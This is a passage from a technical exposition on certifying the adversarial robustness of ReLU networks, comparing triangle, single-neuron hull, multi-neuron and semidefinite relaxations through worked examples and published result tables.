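$$y = M - \mathrm{ReLU}(M - g), \qquad z = m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m),$$

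which leaves every true output unchanged. In the relaxation, y cannot exceed M because a relaxed activation is never negative, and z therefore stays between m and M. But building this network requires knowing M, which is the answer to the certification problem. A classifier must also work for many images, each with its own box. The more useful question is whether one network can have exact relaxed bounds on every box in its domain.

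With one input, this is possible for every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces. Such a function has the form

$$g(t) = at + b + \sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - t_i), \qquad c_i > 0.$$

On an interval [p, q], each neuron's chord meets its ReLU at t = p and t = q. The sum of the chords is a straight line that equals g at both ends, so its maximum is the true maximum. The minimum is also exact, because the lower sides of the triangles reproduce g. Interval arithmetic is weaker here. For example, it bounds $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ on [−1, 1] by 2 instead of 1.

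With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for the larger of two numbers. One network for this function is $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. On the box [0, 1]², the preactivation ranges from −1 to 1, and the chord gives

$$\max(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \;=\; \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 1) \;\le\; 1.5,$$

although the true maximum is 1.

No other network with one hidden layer avoids the problem. Take any such network that computes the function, with input weights $w_i$ and output weights $c_i$. Choose a point p with equal coordinates and a box of radius r around it, so small that the only unstable neurons are those with preactivation 0 at p. Write the input as p + d. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the parts of the function that are not linear must agree:

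$$\sum_{\text{unstable } i} c_i\,|w_i^\top d| \;=\; |d_1 - d_2|.$$

The right-hand side has a kink along the line $d_1 = d_2$. Only neurons whose weights are proportional to (1, −1) have a kink there, so at least one of them must have $c_i > 0$.

The function reaches its true maximum over the box at the corner d = (r, r). For neurons with $c_i > 0$, the chord replaces $|w_i^\top d|$ with $r\|w_i\|_1$, which is never smaller. For the neuron that causes the kink, $|w_i^\top d|$ is 0 at this corner and $r\|w_i\|_1$ is positive. The linear program's value can therefore exceed the true maximum, regardless of the other neurons.

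Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network, however deep, represents functions of this kind with exact bounds if the relaxation treats each neuron separately. Their theorem covers convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, which are simple compared with what an image classifier has to compute.

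Exact bounds are impossible for some functions, but a suitable network can always make the error arbitrarily small. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain arbitrarily closely, with interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range on every box. The limits on exact representation therefore cannot by themselves explain the low certified accuracy on photographs. However, the network may have to be extremely large, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find it.

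## Constraints stronger than one triangle per neuron

The triangle limits a neuron's activation using only its preactivation. In the example network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, −1) both give the first hidden neuron a preactivation of 0, so the triangle lets $h_1$ reach 1 at both. No convex relaxation can lower this limit at (0, 0), because that input is halfway between (1, 1), where $h_1 = 2$, and (−1, −1), where $h_1 = 0$. But (1, −1) is a corner of the square, so it can't be an average of other inputs in the square, and a tighter relaxation could restrict $h_1$ to its true value of 0 there.

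Each triangle also constrains its neuron independently of the others in the layer. At input (0, 0), the triangles allow $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, but $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1 in any average of true runs whose inputs average to (0, 0).

### One neuron over all its inputs

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues took the convex hull of a neuron's activation together with all of its inputs, rather than with its preactivation. Their formulation needs an extra variable per neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same hull without the extra variable, so fast backward passes can also use it. The method still treats each neuron separately, but it overcomes the barrier that Salman and colleagues described.

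Suppose a neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$ and each input lies in a known interval. Let $p_i$ be the end of input i's interval that makes $w_i x_i$ smallest, and $q_i$ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the preactivation when the inputs in I are at $p_i$ and all others are at $q_i$. If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but moving one more input j to $p_j$ makes it negative, then

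$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i(x_i - p_i) \;+\; \ell(I)\,\frac{x_j - p_j}{q_j - p_j}.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is at least the preactivation because moving input j from $q_j$ to $p_j$ lowers the preactivation by more than ℓ(I). The right-hand side is therefore at least the ReLU of the preactivation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with h ≥ 0, $h \ge w^\top x + b$ and the input intervals, describe the hull exactly.

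For the first hidden neuron of the example, ℓ is 2 for the empty set, 0 for either input alone and −2 for both. The theorem gives $h_1 \le 1 + x_1$ and $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$, whose average is the old chord. For the second neuron it gives $h_2 \le 1 + x_1$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Hence

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) \;=\; 2,$$

which is the true maximum. With the old output chord, $z \le \tfrac23(h_1 + h_2)$, the LP value falls from 2 to 4/3, already within the limit of 1.5. Recomputing the output neuron's upper bound lowers it from 2 to 1, and the LP value becomes the exact maximum, 1.

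The hull's advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$ with every input in [−1, 1], the true activation is 0 at any corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1. The hull allows only 0 there, but the triangle allows values up to n/2.

The drawback is that a neuron with d nonzero weights can have up to $\lceil d/2 \rceil \binom{d}{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ inequalities, about 5 × 10³⁰ for d = 100. A verifier doesn't have to list them, because it can find the most violated one directly. Given a point from the solver, it sorts the inputs by the fraction of the way each has moved from $p_i$ to $q_i$. It adds inputs to I in increasing order until the next one, which is j, would make ℓ(I) negative. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time version.

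In the example, the solver's point is $x = (1, 0)$ with $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. At this point, the search returns $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$, the two inequalities needed for the proof.

The hull assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box, so in later layers it can be looser than a triangle with good bounds. For the output neuron, with both hidden activations in [0, 2], the theorem gives $z \le h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2$ and $z \le \tfrac12 h_1 + h_2$. At $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, both inequalities allow $z = 1.5$, but the recomputed chord allows only $z = 1$, so it is safest to use the hull and triangle constraints together.

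Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested two algorithms, OptC2V and FastC2V. OptC2V starts from the triangle linear program and adds violated inequalities in three rounds. FastC2V does not use a solver. It runs a backward pass, reconstructs the activations that attain the bound, replaces each neuron's upper line with its most violated inequality, and runs the pass again. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 test images, excluding misclassified ones, and the average seconds per image. The second number in the name of each fully connected network is the layer width.

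| Method | 6×100, digits, ε = 0.026 | 9×200, digits, ε = 0.015 | Small convolutional, digits, ε = 0.12 | Small convolutional, colour, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle LP for every neuron | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
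| Attack found nothing | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

On the seven networks tested, OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle LP. FastC2V was faster than the LP on every network and certified more images on six of them, so one well-chosen inequality per neuron often works better than solving a weaker program exactly. But many images remain undecided. On the first network, there were 413 that OptC2V could not certify and the attack could not break.

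### Several neurons at once

A joint constraint involves the activations of several neurons in a layer. The first relaxation to use joint constraints was k-ReLU, according to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024). k-ReLU, which the verifier kPoly uses, constrains the preactivations and activations of groups of up to k unstable neurons together.

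In the example network, the axes cut the diamond of hidden preactivations into four triangles. The ReLUs are linear on each, so the hull of the whole layer is the hull of five points:

| $(\hat z_1, \hat z_2)$ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(h_1, h_2)$ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Five points in four dimensions form a simplex with five faces. Four of them are the familiar lower sides, $h_i \ge 0$ and $h_i \ge \hat z_i$. The fifth is

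$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; 1 + \tfrac12(\hat z_1 + \hat z_2) \;=\; 1 + x_1.$$

Since $x_1 \le 1$, this inequality again gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ and, with the output bounds recomputed, $z \le 1$. It is stronger than the inequalities for single neurons. For the objective $h_1 + h_2 - x_1$, it gives the true maximum of 1, while the hulls of the separate neurons allow a value of 2 at the input $(0, 0)$.

The computation grows quickly with group size. A group of k neurons has up to $2^k$ activation patterns, and a layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by approximating the hulls instead of computing them exactly. It reports certifying, in the best case, 14 per cent more images than earlier work on ReLU networks. On the four networks in the table above, kPoly certified 441, 506, 347 and 399 images,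 clearly fewer than OptC2V on one network and roughly as many on the others.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from the rules that exact solvers use to decide which neuron to split. They then fix the coefficients of each inequality in advance and search only for the smallest valid constant. In the example, one such inequality is

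$$(h_1 - \tfrac12\hat z_1) + (h_2 - \tfrac12\hat z_2) \;\le\; t.$$

The value of t is the largest of the upper bounds on the left-hand side, computed separately for each on/off combination. Here the left-hand side equals $x_1$, $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $-x_1$ in the four cases, so t = 1, which gives the joint inequality above. The two chords alone give the weaker bound t = 2.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to the first bounding step of Marabou, an exact verifier. With a limit of 235 minutes per query, Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly alone. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it settled only 94, mostly because they took too long. Of the 99 queries gained over DeepPoly alone, 65 came from a single network. Most of the networks used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. The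 experiment is good evidence for choosing neurons selectively, but it doesn't measure the gain on ordinary ReLU networks.

### What joint constraints can make exact

Mao and colleagues consider a relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of every layer, with all its neurons together, regardless of how much computation this requires. They prove that it still fails on some networks.

The network with the L-shaped output set shows why. Suppose later layers compute the smaller of its outputs $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ as $h_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The true result is always 0, but the hull of the L contains (0.5, 0.5), where the later layers output 0.5. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude that point, because it is a valid input to them. Multiplying the output by 100 raises the error to 50, and larger factors raise it without limit.

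Constraints that span several layers don't remove the problem either. Suppose a relaxation takes the exact hull of any run of consecutive layers, up to 90 per cent of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues take a network like the one above and separate its two halves with layers that copy their input unchanged. With enough of these layers, no run within the 90 per cent limit covers both halves, and the error returns. The same argument works for any fraction below 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, the relaxation is the hull of the entire network, which is exact but as hard to compute as f*.

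They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network on which the layer-by-layer hull is exact for a given input set. The proof clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which for a fixed input set makes the triangle relaxation exact too. It therefore doesn't establish an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, although they present the result as one.

Their example of the larger of two numbers is more convincing. For $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on [0, 1]², the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU gives the same bound for every k, because the network has only one unstable neuron and there is nothing to group it with. The hull of that neuron over both inputs includes the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which gives the true maximum of 1. Because the output is linear in $x_2$ and the activation, the hull gives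 exact bounds on every other box too. No ReLU network that computes the maximum achieves this with triangles.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, couple all the neurons at once by using quadratic constraints. The equation h = ReLU(ẑ) is equivalent to

$$h(h - \hat z) = 0, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge \hat z.$$

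The first condition makes h equal to 0 or ẑ, and the other two select the larger. An interval constraint on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint. For example, $-1 \le x_1 \le 1$ is the same as $x_1^2 \le 1$.

The next step, called lifting, collects the constant 1 and all the variables in a vector, here $v = (1, x_1, x_2, h_1, h_2)$, and forms the matrix $P = vv^\top$, which contains every product of two entries of $v$. Each quadratic constraint is linear in the entries of $P$. For the first hidden neuron, $h_1^2 = h_1(x_1 + x_2)$ means that the entry for $h_1^2$ equals the sum of the entries for $h_1x_1$ and $h_1x_2$.

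The problem is still exact, but it is nonconvex because P must have rank one, that is, $P = vv^\top$ for some vector v. The relaxation replaces this condition with the weaker one that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector a. These matrices form a convex set that includes every $vv^\top$, because $a^\top vv^\top a = (a^\top v)^2 \ge 0$. The result is a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on f*. If its solution has rank one, the bound is exact.

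Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the method with the same two hidden neurons as the example network, and their geometric picture gives the bound. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between some vectors. Each variable therefore becomes an arrow, the constant 1 becomes an arrow e of length 1, and a variable's value is the length of its arrow along e. The condition $\vec h \cdot (\vec h - \vec z) = 0$, where $\vec z$ is the arrow of the preactivation, places $\vec h$ on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of $\vec z$. Its value is then at most half the preactivation plus half the length of $\vec z$. Adding the two neurons gives

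$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; x_1 + \tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\big) \;\le\; 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41.$$

The last step holds because the squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4. The bound is attained when $\vec x_1 = e$ and $\vec x_2$ is an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to $e$. The output's preactivation, and therefore the output, is at most √2 ≈ 1.41. This is below the limit of 1.5, so the example network is certified.

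### When the semidefinite bound is tighter

For a single neuron, the triangle is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation. If the preactivation ẑ is an input between l and u, the semidefinite relaxation allows activations up to $\tfrac12\big(\hat z + \sqrt{(l+u)\hat z - lu}\big)$. This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends and lies above it in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. With l = −1 and u = 3, the semidefinite relaxation allows activations up to 0.87 at ẑ = 0, and the triangle allows them up to 0.75.

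Raghunathan and colleagues write that the semidefinite relaxation is tighter when there are several neurons, but putting neurons in the same program tightens it only if they share inputs. Adding the chord inequalities to the semidefinite program ensures it is never looser than a linear program with the same neuron bounds.

No fixed ranking holds against the other methods either, as two objectives on the example's hidden layer show:

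| Relaxation of the hidden layer | Bound on $h_1 + h_2$ | Bound on $h_1 + h_2 - x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One triangle per neuron | 3 | 2 |
| Each neuron over all its inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| Both neurons jointly | 2 | 1 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 |

The semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter than the triangles in wide layers. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with n inputs in [−1, 1] and n neurons whose weights are randomly 1 or −1, and maximize the sum of the activations. The LP value is at least n²/2, because at the zero input every triangle allows an activation of n/2. With high probability, the semidefinite value is at most a constant times $n^{1.5}$.

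They also compared the two on 1,000 handwritten digits with ε = 0.1:

| Network | Attack succeeds | Semidefinite program fails to certify | Linear program fails to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with a bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Two layers, trained with Wong and Kolter's method | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Four layers, trained on PGD examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The first row is the fairest evidence of a large gain, because interval arithmetic gives exact neuron bounds for a network with one hidden layer. In the last row, both programs used interval bounds in the deeper layers, and tighter bounds there would have helped the linear program.

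*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies when the semidefinite certificate is exact. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the main result of that paper is that the certificate is tight for one hidden layer under mild technical assumptions. The bound for the example's hidden layer is 2.41 and the true maximum is 2, so these assumptions must exclude some simple cases. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio tighten the program with further linear constraints and close the remaining gap by splitting.

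### Cost and network size

The matrix P has a row and a column for every input and neuron. For the four-layer network above, with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, it has about 645,000 distinct entries, while the linear program needs 1,134 variables. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program 5 minutes. They could not run the semidefinite program on large convolutional networks with the solvers then available.

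Solvers have improved since, but in 2026 Chiu and colleagues still describe full semidefinite programs as too computationally demanding above about 10,000 neurons, while backward passes handle networks with millions. Semidefinite programs are also too demanding to use for bounding every hidden neuron, so those bounds have to come from a method that needs less computation.

SDP-CROWN and its affine-image successor avoid the large matrix. They derive linear bounds from the semidefinite relaxation of one layer at a time and use them in an ordinary backward pass. The newer method replaces a semidefinite constraint with a simpler condition, a version of diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and checking this takes only additions. Without splitting, the method averaged between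 2 and 25 seconds per image on the networks that Chiu and colleagues tested. These times show that ideas from semidefinite programming can be made fast for Euclidean balls, but not that the full semidefinite program scales.
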